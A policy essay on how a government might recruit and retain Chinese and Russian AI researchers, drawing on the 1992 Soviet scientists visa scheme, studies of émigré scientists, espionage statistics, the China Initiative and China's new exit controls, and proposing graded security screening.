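Applicants had to prove their expertise with their Soviet employment record and either a letter from the head of a US agency or two letters from recognised experts, according to the Immigration and Naturalization Service's *INS Final Rule on Permanent Residence for Soviet Scientists* (1997). The service issued its first rules seven months after the act passed and revised them in October 1995, when it limited eligibility to fields that could contribute to missiles or weapons of mass destruction. Officials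 had to approve each petition by October 1996, so applicants could lose a place if their petitions were processed too slowly. The service published the final rule almost four months after that deadline. In 2002, Congress revived the scheme for another four years and raised the limit to 950.

Ordinary migration brought far more people. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that 218,561 Soviet citizens immigrated legally between 1983 and 1993, and that some of them solved problems that American scientists had been unable to solve for years. Others found no suitable work. Spector's *Emigre Soviet Scientists Remain Jobless in US Despite Experience* describes Alexander Bolonkin, a mathematician specialising in aerodynamics who had spent ten years in a Soviet prison camp and was still learning English a year and a half after he arrived.

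Western governments also tried paying weapons scientists to stay where they were. The International Science and Technology Center, which the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up in 1992, funded civilian research by former weapons scientists. Russia alone had 10,000 to 20,000 people at the core of its work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, according to the National Research Council's *Emigration of Scientists and Engineers* (1996). The 750 American visas would have covered at most 8 percent of them.

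The National Research Council found that emigration was a fairly small part of the loss to Russian science. Slightly over 2,000 people a year left Russia's science sector to go abroad between 1990 and 1993, while employment in research institutes across the former Soviet Union fell by 40 percent between 1989 and 1993. Institute directors said many of their best people had taken commercial jobs in Russia, which did more damage than emigration. A rival state can therefore lose researchers without any other country gaining them.

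The Center depended on Russia's cooperation, and Russia eventually withdrew. The Chinese government would be very unlikely to let foreign governments pay China's AI researchers to switch research fields. The closest present equivalent would be joint work on AI safety that both governments had approved.

### The Russian visa proposal

The 2022 White House request, which Congress did not adopt, covered Russians with a master's degree or doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They would not have needed an employer to sponsor them, and officials would have aimed to decide within 90 days, according to Visa Lawyer Blog's *President Biden Eyes Russian STEM Talent*.

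Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist, introduced a similar bill in May 2025 with Jay Obernolte, who also sponsored the testing-centre bill. It would admit up to 3,000 Russian scientists a year for four years. T-invariant, a publication for Russian-speaking scientists, reports in *Brains Won't Drain Themselves* that no committee has considered the bill. Foster's office confirmed that it includes no money to support the scientists.

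In practice, entry has become harder. The United States has sanctioned more than 200 Russian universities, and consulates have refused visas to a growing number of scientists since 2022, according to DW's *Reports* (2024). One Russian physicist told T-invariant that security checks for a two-week visit could take a year or longer. A scientist who cannot attend an interview, give a talk or write papers with American colleagues will struggle to find a job in the United States, even if the immigrant visa takes only 90 days.

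Debating such a bill can also endanger the people it is meant to help. A scientist whom the United States had refused a visa feared that Russia would detain people pre-emptively during the debate, and he would rather Congress dropped the bill than debated it slowly. This is only one person's view, but a government can reduce the danger by funding posts and speeding up checks before it advertises a scheme to weaken Russia.

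### What émigrés did for the receiving country

The best-known study of refugee scientists is by the economists Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger. They compared patents by US inventors in the fields of chemists who fled Nazi Germany with patents in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields. Émigrés might have worked in fields that were about to grow anyway, so the economists also used the earlier fields of chemists whom the Nazis had dismissed to predict where émigrés would have an effect, and again found a substantial increase. The increase came mostly from new researchers entering these fields, not from established inventors producing more.

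George Borjas and Kirk Doran found less benefit from the Soviet mathematicians who arrived after 1992. They compared American mathematicians whose subjects overlapped heavily with Soviet strengths to Americans in other subjects. Those facing more Soviet competition published less, wrote fewer outstanding papers and more often moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. The newcomers' own work roughly made up for this decline, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the newcomers greatly increased total output.

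Moser and her colleagues counted patents in whole fields, including those of people who entered later, whereas Borjas and Doran followed mathematicians who already had careers. The conditions probably differed too. Chemical companies could hire more people to develop a promising idea, but mathematics posts and journal space were limited, so a Soviet mathematician who got either could displace an American.

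AI research has both kinds of workplace. A growing company can hire a Chinese researcher and give her a new team, much as chemical companies expanded around émigrés' ideas. A university with one vacancy and a fixed allowance of computing time is more like the mathematics departments. A recruitment programme that places people in universities should therefore pay for additional posts and computing time.

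Restrictions can also deter people whom they exempt. *Immigration and Innovation* (Moser, Parsa and San, 2025) examines the American quotas of the 1920s, which aimed to reduce low-skilled immigration from Eastern and Southern Europe. The quotas exempted scientists and students, yet fewer scientists from these regions came to study and work. An earlier version of the paper, *Immigration, Science and Invention* (Moser and San, 2019), estimated that American science was missing about 1,170 of these scientists by the 1950s. A government that announces harsh general limits therefore cannot assume that the researchers it exempts will still come.

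### How large is the espionage risk?

Security officials describe Chinese technology theft as a large and continuing threat. In January 2022, then FBI director Christopher Wray said the bureau had more than 2,000 investigations into Chinese government attempts to steal American information and technology, and opened a new case about every 12 hours. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) still cites his figures. In July 2026, former officials told Congress that agencies had not kept up with the theft (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

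Investigations are a poor measure of how many researchers spy, because many end without charges and many concern hackers or companies. The *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022), from the Washington think tank CSIS, counted 152 publicly reported cases. Where CSIS could identify the people involved, 45 percent were Chinese soldiers or officials and 30 percent were private Chinese citizens. But 33 percent of cases involved people who were not Chinese, usually Americans whom Chinese officials had recruited. (The categories overlap.) A screening system that looked only at Chinese nationals would miss many of these people.

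A few thefts can still do great harm. The economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson, cited in the Cato Institute's review of espionage and immigration, examined East German intelligence files. They found that stolen Western technology noticeably narrowed East Germany's productivity gap with West Germany, and that relatively few valuable pieces of information accounted for most of the benefit. This supports strict protection for model weights and a small number of training methods much more than it supports suspecting everyone who works on machine learning.

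Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Nikkei Asia that Chinese researchers do a quarter to a third of American AI research, and that this contribution far outweighs any plausible losses from theft. He is probably right about the overall balance, but a government does not have to accept or reject Chinese researchers as a group. It can keep most of the benefit while limiting who can copy a model's weights.

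### What the China Initiative found

The US Justice Department started the China Initiative in 2018 with the stated aims of prosecuting trade secret theft, hacking and economic espionage, and protecting infrastructure and supply chains. It led to some serious convictions, including that of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to obtain secrets about aircraft engines.

The cases against academics were different. Rowe found in the *William & Mary Law Review* that nearly all the prosecutions of professors ended in a conviction for some crime, but that prosecutors had not charged any professor with economic espionage. Two prosecutions failed entirely. Samson (2026) reports in *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* that the government dropped its charges against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology after 371 days, and that a court acquitted Anming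 Hu because prosecutors could not show that he had misled NASA.

Two analyses of the Economic Espionage Act, the main US law against stealing trade secrets, suggest that the problem went beyond professors. *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, found that the share of defendants with Chinese names rose from 17 percent between 1997 and 2009 to 52 percent afterwards. That rise could reflect more theft, more suspicion or both. But *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act*, from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports that courts were more likely to acquit defendants of Chinese heritage or dismiss their cases, although prosecutors charged them with more counts on average. Prosecutors therefore seem to have brought weaker cases against them. Defendants with Chinese names also received harsher sentences when convicted.

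Samson reports that annual departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose from 900 in 2010 to more than 2,600 in 2021. *重启“中国行动计划”？* (“Restarting the China Initiative?”) (Zhang, 2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, cites a study by researchers at Princeton, Harvard and MIT that found departures had risen 75 percent since the China Initiative began, to 2,621 in 2021. If the starting point was 2018, departures grew by about 7 percent a year before the initiative and about 20 percent a year during it. Had the earlier pace continued, about 800 fewer scientists would have left in 2021.

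The 800 departures are at best an upper estimate of the policy's effect, because the pandemic and better Chinese laboratories also led people to leave. Still, 800 departures in one year is a large loss compared with the results of the prosecutions, which exposed no economic espionage by professors. The Justice Department closed the initiative in 2022.

### American pressure on Chinese researchers now

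In September 2025 a House committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package. The accompanying report included an instruction for the department to restore the initiative's policies. Congress removed the instruction in January 2026, after 82 organisations supported a letter against it.

Two lawyers say much of the pressure of the China Initiative has returned under no official name. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who now defends researchers, described a "large uptick" in investigations, most of which had not led to charges (Seth, 2026, *‘China Initiative 2.0’*). Clay Zhu, a California lawyer, said authorities now prefer civil measures to criminal trials (NextShark, *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*). Both lawyers see researchers who need legal help, so they cannot say how common such treatment is among all Chinese researchers.

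Some investigations do uncover offences. Youhuang Xiang, a researcher at Indiana University, spent four months in detention before pleading guilty in April 2026 in a case about smuggled *E. coli* material, and the government deported him. His plea does not settle whether bringing in biological samples without a permit threatens national security.

Students also face visa limits. In 2020 Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military modernisation, and Biden kept the restriction. The present administration has begun revoking the visas of students with ties to the Chinese government. "Ties" could mean current work for an intelligence agency or a scholarship from years ago, and a recruitment programme cannot work if officials treat the two alike.

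John C. Yang, the head of the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, asked Congress to separate targeted enforcement from ethnic profiling. Even the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which calls for much stronger action against Chinese espionage in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), accepts that the movement of talent is legitimate and can help innovation. Security agencies gain little from pursuing weak cases, which use up investigators' time and make Chinese researchers less willing to report a real approach by a spy.

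### Chinese exit controls

The Chinese researchers a rival would most want are now the hardest to recruit. In 2025 Chinese authorities advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States. By May 2026 agencies required some staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials choose these people for their importance to the country as well as their rank. China had long applied such controls to nuclear scientists and executives of state companies, but rarely to people at private companies.

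Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, increased Chinese officials' fears of losing technology. China told Meta to undo the deal and reportedly stopped two of Manus's founders from leaving the country while it investigated.

In September China extended the controls to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who now need approval even for short trips, according to Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*. Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources, who did not know how many families the rule covered, and the responsible ministry did not comment.

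These approvals are separate from the exit regulation that China published in July and that took effect on 15 September. Article 4 of the regulation, issued by the State Council (2026), lets ministries stop citizens who break export-control or technology-transfer rules from leaving the country if the breach may endanger industrial or technological security. The article sets no maximum period for a ban. Officials must normally explain a ban in writing and name a route of appeal, but they can say nothing if telling the person might affect national security.

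*841 号令深度解读* (Song and Guan, 2026), an analysis for the law firm Han Kun, confirms that the regulation adds no general requirement for citizens to get permission to leave China, so most students can still study abroad. But its security terms are broad. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that outsiders would learn how China used its powers only from actual cases (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

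The travel controls may drive away some of the people they are meant to keep, because an engineer who expects to lose the freedom to travel once she becomes important has a reason to leave early in her career. Foreign universities are therefore likely to have more success with doctoral students and young engineers than with the heads of DeepSeek's research teams.

### A recruitment programme in steps

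**Eligibility.** The office should choose people for a specific skill, judged by their past work. It can ask for two letters from experts, as the Soviet scheme did, but should not require one from a US agency, which a young researcher abroad would struggle to get. If an applicant's degree is from a university with military laboratories, the office should ask about the applicant's own work. Recruits must also promise not to bring a former employer's code or documents, because otherwise the programme would become a way of stealing trade secrets.

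Officials should not send unexpected job offers to people in China or Russia, because the message alone might lead to the recipient losing their passport. They can instead open vacancies to all nationalities and let interested people make contact once they are in another country. Staff should also be careful about travelling to meet candidates. AFP reported that Min Zin, a US citizen, has been held in China since June 2026 on suspicion of breaking Chinese law, and that Washington considers the detention improper.

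The programme should issue a short-stay visa in time for an interview, then decide the long-term applications of the candidate, their partner and their children within 90 days. It should not help anyone leave their country on false papers. If a candidate's own government refuses permission to travel, the office may have to wait, however valuable the candidate would be.

**Graded screening.** The checks should become stricter as the work becomes more sensitive. Britain already does some of this by subject, since many foreign researchers in sensitive technical fields need government clearance before applying for a visa. For AI, the grades could look like this:

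| Work | Checks | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Open research | Identity, past employers, military links, sanctions lists | Public models and data |
| Tests of unreleased models | Also finances and duties to foreign bodies | The model through a monitored connection, if the developer agrees |
| Model weights and security methods | Also a full background investigation | Only the files needed, with every copy recorded |
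| Classified work | National security vetting | Information the person needs for the job |

Because spies are rare, even a good check can flag more honest applicants than spies. Suppose five of 1,000 applicants work for a foreign intelligence service, and the check flags 80 percent of spies and 5 percent of honest applicants. It would flag four spies and about 50 honest people, and miss one spy. A flag should therefore lead to further investigation, not automatic refusal. Limits on access are also needed to restrict any spy who passes the check.

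The programme should place recruits according to the sensitivity of the work, in jobs they can do fully from the first day. A language course and a mentor would help some recruits avoid the trouble Soviet scientists had finding work.

**Protection of family.** Relatives who remain in China or Russia are the hardest problem. A security service can threaten a researcher's parents without anyone in the host country knowing. The programme can keep names out of press releases, bring partners and children at the same time, and provide a confidential contact for reporting threats. It must not dismiss anyone just for reporting a threat, or others will stay silent. The programme cannot protect relatives who stay behind, and it should tell applicants so before they accept.

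An applicant who fails a security check should receive written reasons, a chance to respond and an appeal decided by people who did not make the original decision. If the evidence is secret, a cleared lawyer could see it on the applicant's behalf. The programme should also publish refusal rates by country of birth, so that outsiders can look for the kind of bias that appeared in espionage prosecutions.

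### Example: an open university post

In a hypothetical case, a Chinese citizen who specialises in finding mistakes that AI agents make during long tasks finishes a doctorate in Toronto in 2027. She applies on 1 March for a funded post at an American university, and two experts confirm her skill. The screening officer finds that her first university does military research, so he asks which laboratory she worked in, who funded it and whether a state scholarship obliges her to return to China.

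She studied mathematics there, did no military work and owes no service. The officer approves her by 30 May, and she starts in September. She uses public models, publishes her results and has no access to the university's restricted projects. If the check runs late, she can begin the same work from Toronto.

A year later, a developer invites her to test an unreleased model, which requires the second grade of screening. If officials refuse clearance, she can appeal and keep her university job in the meantime. If she had worked on missile guidance in China, the officer would have sent her first application to a security panel, even though the post was open.

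### Example: a classified post

Suppose a Chinese-born specialist in network attacks arrives in 2027, and an assessment team wants her to compare the behaviour of AI models with secret reports of real attacks. In the United States, she could not start immediately because the job normally requires citizenship. If she applied for an EB-1A green card in January 2027 and waits stayed the same, she would receive it around May 2030 and could apply for citizenship in 2035. Allowing time for the citizenship decision and a Top Secret investigation, she could begin in 2036 or 2037.

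Under Britain's residence rules, she could usually see secret information from about 2029, but could do regular top secret work only from about 2037. An American team that needs a classified analyst by 2030 should therefore hire somebody else for that post. In the meantime, she could do unclassified testing at UK AISI or an American non-profit.

The researcher could still fail vetting because her parents live in China and are open to pressure. The decision letter should explain, as far as secrecy allows, that the refusal reflects her exposure and not her honesty. Her employer should promise from the start that she can keep the unclassified job if she fails. Otherwise she would spend years working towards a decision that might end her career through no fault of her own.

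### Keeping the people who have already come

If a Chinese researcher in California stays when she would otherwise have gone home, the United States has one more researcher and China has one fewer, just as if she had been recruited from Beijing. She is also easier to help than a researcher still in China, because exit controls can no longer prevent her from leaving and officials can check years of her work and residence locally.

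Congress tried both approaches in October 1992. Fifteen days before the Soviet scheme, it passed the *Chinese Student Protection Act of 1992*, which offered permanent residence to certain Chinese citizens who were already in the United States after the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Roughly 50,000 people benefited, while the Soviet scheme was limited to 750 scientists. Many of the 50,000 were not scientists, and some would have stayed anyway, but the law needed no recruitment office, job placement or secret contact with people abroad.

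Retaining researchers can be much cheaper than recruiting them, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a government spends $5,000 each on faster residence decisions for 1,000 Chinese AI researchers. At the 2.3 percent annual loss in the Carnegie study, about 67 of them would leave within three years. If the faster decisions kept half of those, each additional researcher would cost about $150,000. Now suppose the government pays for 100 new posts for recruits from abroad, at $200,000 a year each for three years. If half the recruits would have come anyway, each additional one costs $1.2 million. Retention is cheaper mostly because existing employers already pay the researchers who stay. The calculation also favors retention by generously assuming that faster decisions would halve departures.

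T-invariant makes the same argument for Russian researchers. Many have already left for other countries or work in America on temporary visas, and giving them secure status would be simpler than bringing people out of Russia. It would also avoid the danger, to governments and researchers alike, of approaching someone under surveillance.

Retaining researchers already in America does not bring in engineers who never left China, so a small programme to recruit them is still worthwhile. But candidates will ask Chinese colleagues in America how the government treats them. Steven Kivelson, a Stanford physicist whom Zhang quotes, thinks policies like the China Initiative may harm the American economy and security more than any loss of intellectual property. A state newspaper in Beijing has an obvious reason to print that opinion, and Kivelson has no figures to support the comparison. The United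 States can still improve its treatment of these researchers at little cost, by giving those who pass their checks a residence decision on a fixed date and by requiring specific evidence before it investigates them again.
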